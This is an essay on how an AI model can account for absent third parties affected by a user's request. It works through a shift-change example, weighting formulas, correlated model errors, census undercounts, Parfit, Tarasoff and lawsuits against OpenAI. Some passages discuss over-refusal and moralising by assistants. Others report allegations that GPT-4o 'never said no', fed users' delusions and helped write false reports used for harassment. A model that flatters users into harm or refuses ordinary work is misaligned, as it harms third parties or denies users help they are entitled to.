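Here $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward and $s'$ is the state in which it leaves the world. Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the future reward someone else could expect from that state. The agent may not know what others want, so it considers several possible value functions and weights each by its probability, $P(V)$. The number $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent cares about itself and about others. The father's expected stake is the same kind of average, taken over one case in which he depends on Dana and another in which he doesn't.

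In one experiment, two agents on a small grid each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. They acted at the same time, so the researchers used a variant of the formula that counts the other agent's reward at every step.

| Coefficient for the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
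| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. An agent that cares even slightly about others will therefore avoid doing them great harm when it loses little by avoiding it. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

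A large coefficient can make the learning agent give up more to protect another agent than that agent would lose. In another example, one agent's garden lies on the shortest route to an exit, and the owner loses 20 points when someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the learning agent walks round the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps a third agent out, although the owner would lose only 20 points if that agent crossed. A developer who raised the coefficient because the owner's loss was large would be counting the stake twice, since the 20 points already measure the loss.

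Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues supplied the value functions themselves and did not address how an agent could obtain realistic ones. They acknowledged that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find. Their method doesn't require the agent to know how many others there are, but if none of the value functions reflects a person's interests, that person has no influence on what the agent learns.

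## What happens to the weights when some people are never noticed

When an assistant weights people by their stakes, each person's weight is their share of the total stakes it knows about. If it misses someone, the total is too small and everyone else's share is too large. This always includes the user's share, because the assistant never overlooks the person typing. Whether the user's preferred option also does better depends on what the missing people would have wanted.

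### When everyone absent opposes the user

Let $s$ be the user's stake and $S$ the total stake of the absent parties, and suppose for now that all of them would be worse off under the user's option. The *counted share*, $d$, is the part of $S$ that enters the weighing, from 0 to 1. The assistant then sees a total stake of $s + dS$, so the user's weight is

$$\frac{s}{s + dS}$$

and the user's option wins whenever $s > dS$. If the user has more at stake than everyone else combined, that option deserves to win and does so whatever the assistant misses. If the user has less at stake, it should lose, but it wins anyway once $d$ falls below $s/S$.

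In the night-shift case, the manager has 40 points at stake and the absent parties have 60, so the result flips when less than two thirds of the absent parties' stake is counted.

| Absent parties counted | Counted share | Manager's weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and her father | 1 | 40% | B wins, 60 to 40 |
| Dana only | 0.58 | 53% | A wins, 40 to 35 |
| Her father only | 0.42 | 62% | A wins, 40 to 25 |
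| Neither | 0 | 100% | A wins, 40 to 0 |

The request names Dana, so the last two rows are unlikely. The second row is the realistic danger, because an assistant can easily overlook three words on a rota. It would then recommend moving Dana on Monday, which leaves the people involved 20 points worse off in total than giving her notice would.

The assistant follows the formula in every row. The weights add up to 100%, and the ratio of Dana's weight to the manager's is 35 to 40 whether or not her father is on the list. Someone who checked the calculation without knowing about him would find no error.

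The assistant can sometimes overlook much of what absent people have at stake and still make the right decision. If the manager had only 10 points at stake, the assistant could miss almost five sixths of the absent people's stake and still choose B. If the manager had 55, missing a tenth of it would lead the assistant to the wrong answer. Close decisions therefore need the most careful search for absent people who are affected.

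A good average doesn't guarantee good decisions either, because the two-thirds threshold applies to each conversation separately. Suppose the assistant always notices Dana and notices her father in 70% of conversations like this one. The average counted share is 0.875, which is above the threshold, but the assistant still chooses the wrong option 30% of the time.

### Missed people who agree with the user

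Absent people's interests don't always conflict with the user's. Suppose a colleague would have to cover the nights during Dana's two weeks' notice and would lose 30 points as a result. The colleague is better off if Dana moves on Monday, so option A now scores higher, 70 to 60.

An assistant that noticed everyone except the colleague would choose B by 60 to 40, and this time the mistake would hurt the manager. If it missed both the colleague and Dana's father, it would choose A by 40 to 35, which is right by luck. The effect depends on the difference between the stakes it misses on each side, so leaving people out doesn't always favor the same option.

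This rules out adding some weight against the user by default as a correction. Suppose the assistant always gave B an extra 15 points. In the original case, this would make up for failing to notice Dana's father, and B would win by 50 to 40. But once the colleague is involved, B would win by 75 to 70 even if the assistant had noticed everybody, although A is the better option.

The people an assistant misses may still oppose the user more often than not, if users generally mention their allies and leave out their opponents. A manager who knew that a colleague was dreading two weeks of nights would have a reason to mention it, because it supports the request, and less reason to mention Dana's father. This pattern is plausible, but users also forget allies, and a developer would need evidence from real requests before building that assumption into an assistant.

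### Why the same people may be missed repeatedly

Two assistants with the same detection rate can treat people very differently. Suppose both notice 75% of dependants, but one misses each dependant at random a quarter of the time, while the other always misses the same quarter of them. After ten requests that affect a given dependant, the chance that the first assistant has missed that person every time is less than one in a million. The second assistant will have missed a quarter of all dependants every time.

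An assistant that overlooks absent people at random still does harm and still favours users, whom it never overlooks, but it spreads the harm around. If it overlooks people systematically, some of them are harmed again and again for everyone else's convenience.

An assistant is likely to miss certain kinds of people systematically. Dependants are usually one step further from the request than the person it names, so an assistant finds them only if it asks who relies on that person. People who leave few written traces are also hard to find by reading. For example, a grandmother who looks after the children but has no email address won't turn up in a search of the family's calendar. In scattered groups, such as drivers, no one has a large enough stake to stand out.

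Using a different assistant may not help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work on *outcome homogenization*, the extent to which separate systems exclude the same individuals, particularly when they share components such as an underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

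Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 models that scored real résumés. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if 20 firms had chosen applicants independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those rejected may have been poor candidates. Scoring a résumé is also a different task from noticing a tenant's child, so the evidence is indirect, but it counts against assuming that one model will notice the people another misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate the diversity of a group of models.

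*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Some questions may be hard for every model. The child whom they all miss is overlooked whatever the cause, but the cause matters for the remedy. A second model might help if the cause is shared training, but not if the clues are too faint for any model to notice.

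The US census has missed some of the same groups for decades, even though it tries to count everyone. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *2020 Census* (2024), the 2020 count had no statistically significant net error for the country as a whole, but it undercounted Black and Hispanic people, young children and renters, and overcounted non-Hispanic white people, homeowners and people over 50. The 2010 census had erred in the same directions. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census*, lists young children and renters among the groups that the census persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020.

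Census counts help determine seats in Congress and the distribution of billions of dollars, so these groups lose influence and money when the census misses them, much as Dana's father loses his 25 points. The comparison also shows why an overall score isn't enough, since a developer who knows only that an assistant counted the right total stake on average could overlook errors that cancel out between groups.

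### Small losses that add up

An assistant can also neglect people it knows about because each of them loses so little. Suppose it tends to write messages that are longer than necessary, and each recipient loses two minutes. No sensible assistant would change a message just to save someone two minutes, but a million such messages waste about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work.

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral mathematics, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that it is a mistake to ignore very small effects when they fall on very large numbers of people. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can notice, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. Parfit then changes the system so that each torturer presses a button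 that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit concludes that these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as they did under the old system. Shrader-Frechette agrees with him in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987), which applies the question to people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak may have harmed too slightly to notice.

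Philosophers disagree about what makes the torturers' acts wrong. In 1984 Parfit thought it safer to appeal to what the torturers do together, because many people believe that a lone torturer who made an unnoticeable difference would do nothing wrong. By 1988 he had changed his mind, and he argued in a draft, *What We Together Do*, that we never need this appeal. The dispute does little to excuse an assistant's developer. One company's design choice lengthens all million messages, so the company is more like a torturer under the old system, who turned the switch a thousand times himself. People can also notice the loss of two minutes.

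It is harder to say whether many small losses can ever be as bad as one large one. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* describes this as an open issue in the literature that followed Parfit's chapter. Stake-proportional weighting implies that they can, because it adds all stakes together. Someone who rejects that view could still object when the small losses fall on the same person, such as a clerk who loses an hour a day to 30 of these messages.

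Even when small losses add up to a large one, it may not be worth having the assistant consider them in every conversation, because the effort of considering them adds up too. If thinking about each recipient's time took three minutes of the user's, a million users would lose 50,000 hours to save 33,000. An assistant can reasonably ignore a tiny loss in one conversation, but its developer should still address the total. The developer can do this better by dealing with the problem once, training the assistant to write shorter messages.

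### Dividing by the detection rate

Survey statisticians have a standard way to deal with people whom a sample is likely to miss. It comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. If a survey had a one-in-four chance of including someone, the statistician counts that person four times, to stand for three similar people whom the survey left out. In general, the estimate of a total is

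$$\sum_{i \text{ in the sample}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the value for person $i$ and $p_i$ the chance of including them. Each person contributes $y_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and nothing otherwise, which averages out at $y_i$. The estimate is therefore right on average.

An assistant could treat its detection rates the same way. Suppose it notices one in four dependants like Dana's father. When it notices him, it divides his 25 points by 0.25 and counts him at 100. Over four similar conversations, he gets 100 points once and nothing three times, an average of 25.

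But the assistant has to decide each conversation separately. In the first, it notices the father, so B wins by 135 to 40 and the manager's weight falls from 40% to 23%. In the other three, it misses him and A wins by 40 to 35. Without the correction, the same options would have won, so the correction changed the weights a great deal but none of the decisions.

The correction can also make decisions worse. If the manager had 80 points at stake, A would be the better option, by 80 to 60. An uncorrected assistant would choose A whether or not it noticed the father, but a corrected one would choose B, by 135 to 80, whenever it noticed him. Inflating his stake could help only if the assistant had missed someone else who also favoured B, and his extra points happened to make up for that person's missing ones.

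*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells the statistician Debabrata Basu's story about this weakness. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. He would like to weigh Sambo, who is about average, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random choice, so they give Sambo a 99% chance of selection and divide the remaining 1% equally among the other 49. If they draw Sambo, the formula's estimate for the whole herd is barely more than Sambo's own weight. If they draw Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The formula gives the correct total when averaged over all possible draws, even though every individual estimate is absurd.

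The formula works best when the units with the largest values are also the most likely to be chosen. *Smoothing, sampling, Basu's elephants* (Einbeck, Augustin and Singer, 2007) explains that the estimate doesn't vary at all if the chances are exactly proportional to the values. An assistant may face nearly the opposite situation with dependants, because they can have a lot at stake and still be hard to notice.

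Statisticians often use a more stable version, the Hájek estimator, which divides the result by the sum of the multipliers. Datta and Polson report that it does better than the original when cases with large values have small chances of selection. Using it would make an assistant's numbers less extreme, but it would divide both options' totals by the same amount, so their ranking would not change.

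The method also has two more basic problems. First, a developer has to estimate detection rates, whereas a survey's designers choose the chances of selection. An estimate of one in four when the true rate is one in two would double-count everyone in the group. Second, no multiplier can help people the assistant never detects, because there is nobody to apply it to. The method is more useful for estimating how much stake an assistant misses over thousands of conversations, where errors in single cases may average out.

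### Reserving weight for people nobody noticed

A developer could use such an estimate to reserve some weight for people the assistant fails to notice. Suppose reviewers study several hundred requests to change someone's shifts and find that the assistant usually misses 20 points of stake against the user's option and 8 points in favour of it. In future requests of this kind, the assistant could add the difference, 12 points, to the side opposing the user. If it then missed Dana's father, B would still win, by 47 to 40.

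The reviewers need to find out what the missing people would have wanted as well as how much they had at stake. If the 28 points were split equally, for example, the assistant would add 14 to each side, and A would still win by 54 to 49, even though the manager's weight would change.

Even an accurate reserve will cause some mistakes, because it corrects for the typical request rather than the one at hand. In the case with the colleague, an assistant that noticed everyone would find A ahead by 70 to 60. Adding 12 points to B for people the assistant hadn't missed would put B ahead by 72 to 70. A reserve is therefore worth having only if it fixes more decisions than it spoils, which is more likely when the reviewers look at narrow categories of request.

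After each census, the US Census Bureau surveys a separate sample of households and compares the results with its count. In 2022 it used this survey to estimate that it had undercounted the Black population by 3.30%. A developer could similarly have reviewers investigate a sample of requests independently, then compare their lists of affected people with the assistant's.

An audit can miss some of the same people as the original count. GAO explains that the census follow-up survey leaves out prisons, college dormitories and nursing homes, so it covered about 8 million fewer people than the census. The survey found an undercount of adults aged 18 to 29, while a separate estimate, based on sources such as birth and death records, found an overcount. The two results probably differ because the survey excluded university housing. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census*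 (2023), the range of the estimates for Hispanic children and young adults is too wide to be useful.

Auditing an assistant carries the same kind of danger if the audit relies on the same clues the assistant had. Reviewers who see only the manager's message and the rota may also skip the note about Dana's father. If the reviewer is another model, it may also share the assistant's errors. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Reviewers who sometimes speak to the people concerned are more likely to find what everyone else missed.

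### Protections that don't depend on noticing anyone

A rule can protect people whether or not the assistant knows they exist. Suppose an assistant always suggests two weeks' notice for a shift change unless there is an emergency. Dana's father benefits even if the rota doesn't mention him, and so do an evening student and a parent whose childminder leaves at six. The assistant doesn't have to infer anything about Dana's private life, and she can know the rule in advance.

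The drawback of a fixed rule is that it does not account for differences in stakes. It gives the same notice to someone who would lose a job and someone who would have to reschedule a haircut. It is also wrong in the colleague's case, where moving Dana on Monday is better overall.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how well the assistant detects people. Suppose that 100 of 200 requests are like the original case, where B is better by 20 points, and the other 100 involve the colleague, so that A is better by 10. A rule that always picks B is wrong by 10 points in 100 cases, so it loses 1,000 points compared with perfect decisions. Suppose instead that the assistant weighs stakes and misses only Dana's father. If it notices him a quarter of the time, it makes 75 mistakes of 20 points each and loses 1,500. If it notices him three quarters of the time, it loses 500. Weighing stakes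 loses fewer points than the rule only if the assistant notices him more than half the time.

Real requests are more varied, but the general point should hold. Fixed protections make the most sense where an assistant often fails to notice the people affected and the rule would seldom do much harm. Weighing makes more sense where the assistant can identify them and their stakes differ widely. A developer can also use rules to set a minimum and let the assistant weigh whatever the rules leave open.

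Rules still require foresight, since somebody has to think of the kind of loss the rule will prevent. A rule about notice protects Dana's father from a sudden change, but not from being left alone at night indefinitely.

### Letting someone stand in for the missing

Political thinkers have faced a version of this problem because parliaments make decisions for people who can't vote. In a 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe, printed in his *Miscellaneous Writings*, the statesman Edmund Burke describes *virtual representation*, in which representatives share the interests, feelings and desires of people who did not elect them. Burke thinks it is often better than elected representation, since voters can choose badly but shared interests are rarely mistaken.

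People an assistant has noticed can virtually represent people it hasn't. Dana and her father both do better with notice, so an assistant that counts her interests also supports his. But her 35 points only favor B, and B loses without his 25. If Dana wanted the night pay while her father needed her at home, she wouldn't represent him at all.

Burke adds that virtual representation can't last long without "a substratum in the actual", by which he means some real relationship between the representatives and the people they stand for. Irish Catholics could neither vote nor sit in the Irish parliament, and Burke says that thousands of people in Ireland had never had a conversation with a Catholic. He therefore denies that members of that parliament virtually represented Catholics. An assistant that never hears from shift workers or their families is in a similar position. It may have read a great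 deal about them, but they can't tell it when it is wrong.

American courts let some people represent others in a lawsuit, but only within limits. In *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court explained that a few people may sue on behalf of many if they share the same class of interests and fairly represent those who are absent. But in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), as Casebriefs summarises it, the Court refused to bar a man's lawsuit merely because someone else had "virtually represented" him in an earlier one. The same limit suits an assistant. Even if it has already considered Dana's probable interests, it should listen to her just as carefully when she replies to the message.

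Another approach is to appoint someone to speak for the absent. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested this in *Negotiating with the future* (2016), using a game in which groups of three students played one after another, like generations. Each group chose between sharing 3,600 yen, which reduced what every later group could earn by 900 yen, and sharing 2,700 yen, which left later groups' options unchanged. In some groups, one member was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that member was still paid from the current group's share.

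Groups with such a proxy made the sustainable choice 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without one. The other members of these groups also spoke up for later groups more often, so the proxy affected the whole discussion. The proxy made the most difference in groups where fewer members were already inclined to help others. The experiment was fairly small, with 60 decisions in 12 chains, and the decisions weren't independent because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen.

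The game was also unusually easy for a proxy because every player had a chart showing exactly how much each later group stood to lose. The experiment therefore shows that a proxy can get people to take a known stake more seriously, but it didn't test whether a proxy can discover a stake nobody knew about.

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that listened to students discussing how to make a campus more sustainable, then used a language model to invent three people whom the decisions might affect, with life stories and objections. The 19 participants said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, and they adopted questions about the cost to small businesses. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have thought of these questions anyway. Some found the model's own questions too general, and one feared the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting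 a wider range of people.

Small business owners and the university's facilities staff came up repeatedly. They are sensible examples, but a model that invents proxies can include only the kinds of people it identifies. If it tends to overlook dependants when it reads a request, it may also overlook them when it chooses whom to represent. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises the related objection that language models lack the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation valuable and tend to pull opinions towards a common baseline.

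A developer can avoid part of this problem by choosing the proxies in advance instead of leaving the choice to the model. For every shift change, for example, the assistant could consider a possible dependant of the employee, even if nothing in the request suggests one. Suppose a quarter of employees have someone who would lose 50 points under a sudden move to nights. The proxy would then add 12.5 points to B, which would win by 47.5 to 40 even if the assistant had never read the note on the rota. Unlike with a general reserve, it is clear which option these points favour, because the developer has decided whom they represent. They still depend on an estimate of how many employees have such dependants, which somebody has to get by asking them.

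## What to do for an absent person in the reply

If an assistant weighs everyone's interests and concludes that Dana should get two weeks' notice, it could soften the manager's message, point out the problem or refuse to write the message. The more a response interferes with the request, the more justification it needs. The table lists the options from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Stake that justifies it | Confidence needed | Cost to the user |
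|---|---|---|---|
| Word the work considerately within the request | Any, even brief embarrassment | Very little | Almost none if the meaning stays the same |
| Mention a likely effect | Enough that a reasonable user would want to know | A specific clue in the request | A sentence to read |
| Ask the user one question | Enough that the answer could change the work | Real doubt about something the user probably knows | A delay |
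| Offer an alternative | More than the user would lose by switching | Better than even odds that it is an improvement | Comparing two versions |
| Decline part of the task | Serious harm or a clear wrong | High, or lower if the harm would be grave and the user has other ways to meet the need | Losing that part of the work |
| Contact or warn someone without the user's permission | Death or serious injury | Credible signs that a person has reviewed | Privacy, and perhaps a visit from the police |

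The confidence needed depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant's concern is real, $b$ the good a response would do if it is, and $k$ the harm it would do if it isn't. The response is worth making when $pb > (1-p)k$, or

$$p > \frac{k}{b+k}$$

Suppose one manager in five would switch to two weeks' notice after reading a sentence about it, and reading it counts as a loss of 1 point. If Dana's father depends on her in the evenings, giving notice is better by 45 points overall, so including the sentence gains 8 points on average (a fifth of 45, minus 1 for reading it). If he doesn't depend on her, moving her on Monday is better by 5 points, so including the sentence loses 2 points on average (1 from persuading some managers to wait and 1 from reading it). The sentence is therefore worth including if the chance that he depends on her is above 20%, and the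 assistant's estimate was 50%.

Refusing to write the message would work less well. The manager could type it in a minute without mentioning notice, and Dana would gain nothing. The assistant should usually choose the mildest response that would do most of the good, because a more intrusive one doesn't always protect the absent person better.

### Changing a draft silently or telling the user

A secretary who types up a curt note may add a "please" without reporting it. Silent changes like this come with no explanation to read and can't sound like a lecture. They are also more likely to reach Dana, because a manager who knows about a change may delete it.

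That last advantage also raises the main objection. The message goes out under the manager's name, and the manager has to answer for it. If the assistant adds "we can work around your other commitments", Dana may rely on a promise the manager never meant to make. The same model also writes for many managers, so a small, consistent bias would change how they all speak to their staff without any of them agreeing to it.

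The assistant can reasonably choose the greeting, the order of points and the tone without comment if the user left them open. It should tell the user when it changes what the message promises, asks for or leaves out. A useful test is whether the user would be annoyed to discover the change later. Few managers would object to an added "thanks", but many would object to a different start date. Adding "Let me know if this clashes with anything" is a less clear case. It sounds like a courtesy, but the assistant should mention it because it invites a reply that the manager may have to act on.

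Sometimes changing the tone of a message also changes its meaning. If an assistant softens a warning about repeated lateness so much that the employee doesn't realise their job is at risk, it has harmed the employee it was trying to protect.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, guidelines are defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Considerate wording would fit well in this category, since a manager who always writes five-word messages probably wants another short one. OpenAI also asked models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. So if the assistant will send the message itself, it should tell the manager about any change first, because the manager may never see a draft.

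Telling the user needn't involve moral argument. "I added a question about clashes; delete it if you've already asked" is enough.

### Moralising and needless refusal

Developers worry about assistants that interfere too much. OpenAI said in 2025 that it preferred rules users could easily override, partly to avoid being paternalistic, and Anthropic's constitution warns against lecturing. In Cooper and Velásquez's 2026 experiment, one of the four models refused more safe requests when told to list stakeholders and trace consequences.

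The complaint is often justified. An assistant that lectures assumes the user hasn't thought about the matter, when the user usually knows far more about it than the assistant. Needless refusals can hurt absent people too. If an assistant won't help with a redundancy letter, the employee still loses the job and may get a more confusing letter.

However, good human assistants raise such points. One might ask, "Doesn't Dana leave at five for her dad?" and then type the message. Few managers would mind, because the question is short and specific and the work still gets done.

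A human assistant might mention effects on absent people a few times a month, but an AI model could add a caveat to every email. Users would soon stop reading the caveats, including the one that mattered. The assistant should therefore mention a particular effect only when something in the request makes it likely and the user may have overlooked it. A general reminder that shift changes can be stressful meets neither condition.

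People also complain about assistants that object too little. In a lawsuit quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model to "never say no" and that the model fed her former boyfriend's delusions. No court has ruled on the claims yet, but the alleged failure is much more serious than an unwanted sentence about notice.

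### The reply about Dana's shifts

For the night-shift request, the assistant could write this draft:

> Hi Dana, I'm moving you to night shifts from Monday. Please let me know by tomorrow if that clashes with anything, so we can talk before Monday. Thanks.

Below it, the assistant could add one sentence for the manager:

> There's a note on the rota that Dana leaves at 5 for her dad, so I've asked about clashes. If Monday can wait, two weeks' notice would give her time to make arrangements.

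The draft keeps Monday because the manager chose it and has authority over the rota. Weighing the stakes favoured notice, but the numbers were guesses, so the assistant has reason to recommend notice but not to impose it. The draft leaves out Dana's father because the note doesn't explain what she does for him, and a colleague might see the message on her phone.

If the manager replies that Monday is fixed and asks the assistant to remove the question, the assistant should do so without repeating the point. If the manager adds that Dana's father can't be alone at night, the assistant has new information about a serious risk and should point out, once, that he will need someone with him from Monday.

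### A contractor's licence and a former partner's address

Suppose a homeowner asks the assistant to check an electrician's licence. Licence registers are public so that customers can do this. The main danger to the electrician is a mistake, such as confusion with someone who has a similar name. A good reply would be: "The register shows Moreno Electrical's licence as active until June, with no disciplinary record. Other firms have similar names, so you may want to check that the licence number matches the one on your quote." If the search also turns up the electrician's divorce or home address, the assistant should leave them out.

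Suppose a user asks for a former partner's address and the times she usually leaves work and goes to the gym. Each fact might be easy to find, but someone who had all of them would know where and when to wait for her. The user may only want to return some books, but a stalker could give the same reason, and the assistant has heard only one side.

In this case, a small chance of harm is enough to justify declining. Suppose refusing a dangerous user would prevent 1,000 points of harm on average, even allowing for other ways of finding her. Refusing a harmless user does 5 points of harm, because the books can reach her another way. Declining is then justified if the chance that the user is dangerous is above $5/1{,}005$, or about 0.5%. The assistant can decline even if the user probably isn't a stalker, and it shouldn't suggest that the user probably is one. It could reply: "I can't help find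 her address or track her daily movements. If you have things to return, a mutual friend could pass them on, and if this is about a court case, a lawyer can arrange delivery of the papers."

This policy disadvantages some users who deserve help. Someone who has fled an abusive partner may want to know where he goes so they can avoid him. The assistant can't tell that user from a stalker, but it can help with a safety plan or an application for a protective order.

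### A fair comparison and invented complaints

Suppose a shop owner sells coffee grinders and wants a web page comparing them with a rival's. The rival may lose sales, but it can't reasonably complain about losing them to a fair comparison. It does have an interest in the claims being true, as do the shoppers who will read them. The assistant could write: "Our grinder holds 300 g of beans and theirs holds 200 g. Ours also costs £15 less, at prices checked on 1 December." It could then tell the owner: "I left out the line about theirs being noisy because I couldn't find a measurement. If you've tested both and can send me the figures, I'll add it."

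The page doesn't have to praise the rival's design, since readers expect a shop to promote its own goods. But if the owner wants to present it as an independent test, leaving out the rival's advantages would mislead readers, and the assistant should say so.

If the owner instead asks for ten reviews from imaginary customers saying the rival's grinders broke, the assistant can be certain the complaints are false, because the owner has asked it to invent them. It should decline that part and keep helping with the rest: "I won't write reviews from customers who don't exist, but I can draft an email asking your real customers for theirs." If the owner says people really have complained about the rival, the assistant can ask to see the complaints before using them.

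### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

The measures described so far protect absent people by changing or withholding the assistant's own work. They may not be enough if a user seems ready to attack somebody regardless of what the assistant writes. The best-known legal treatment of this problem is *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a Supreme Court of California case about therapists.

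The case began when Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley in 1969. According to her parents, he had told his psychologist at a university hospital two months earlier that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana. The psychologist asked the campus police to help confine Poddar. They detained him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken, and nobody warned Tatiana or her parents.

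People normally have no legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it endangers, unless they have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough, even if the victim is a stranger to the therapist. When a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking other steps. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar, so they owed Tatiana no duty.

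The court allowed the parents to amend their complaint and pursue the claim that somebody should have warned their daughter, but it didn't find that the therapists had been negligent.

Professional associations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. It called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims".

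Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, reports that 29 US states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and another 17 permit them to. She argues for a similar but narrow duty for AI companies, covering interactions that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. Users of a general chatbot have a weaker claim to confidentiality than patients, which she thinks makes disclosure easier to justify. But unlike therapists, a company's reviewers may have no training in predicting violence. Much violent talk online also names no target, so it may be unclear whom the company should protect.

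### Lawsuits over harm by chatbot users

Several lawsuits will test whether AI companies have such duties. One concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. In December her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

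A California court has since grouped the estate's suit with others against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case while the state one continues, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Both rulings are procedural and don't decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

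Courthouse News reports that both estates accuse OpenAI of "failure to warn". In product liability law, this usually means failing to tell people about a product's dangers, whereas the duty in *Tarasoff* is to protect a particular person from a particular threat. Adams's estate could therefore win without establishing that a chatbot company must alert anyone when a user becomes dangerous.

The suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, address that duty more directly. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explains that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had examined it. They didn't identify "credible and imminent planning", so the company didn't tell the police.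 She says OpenAI would report the account under its current criteria. She also says the shooter had used a second account, which the company discovered only after the attack.

Those facts come from OpenAI itself. British Columbia also alleges that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Survivors and victims' families are also suing for negligence. OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December the judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). That order concerns public access to evidence, so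 it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was negligent.

A plaintiff whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The woman who alleges that GPT-4o never refused is suing over harassment. She says her former boyfriend used it to write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A judge has ordered his account to stay blocked for now. OpenAI says it suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer says the company refused to act for months. If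 she is right, the assistant could have protected her without warning anyone, by declining to write a clinical report on someone no clinician had examined.

### Alerting the police

OpenAI's public position on reporting threats has become firmer. In an earlier statement quoted by the journalist Al-Sibai, it said it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), it says it does notify them when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. It no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack first. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them, and mental health experts help with difficult cases.

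Al-Sibai describes many users' anger at learning that OpenAI scans conversations and reports some of them. Two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared conversations with a chatbot to confidential ones with a therapist. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo points out that even therapists' confidentiality may not hold when harm is pending.

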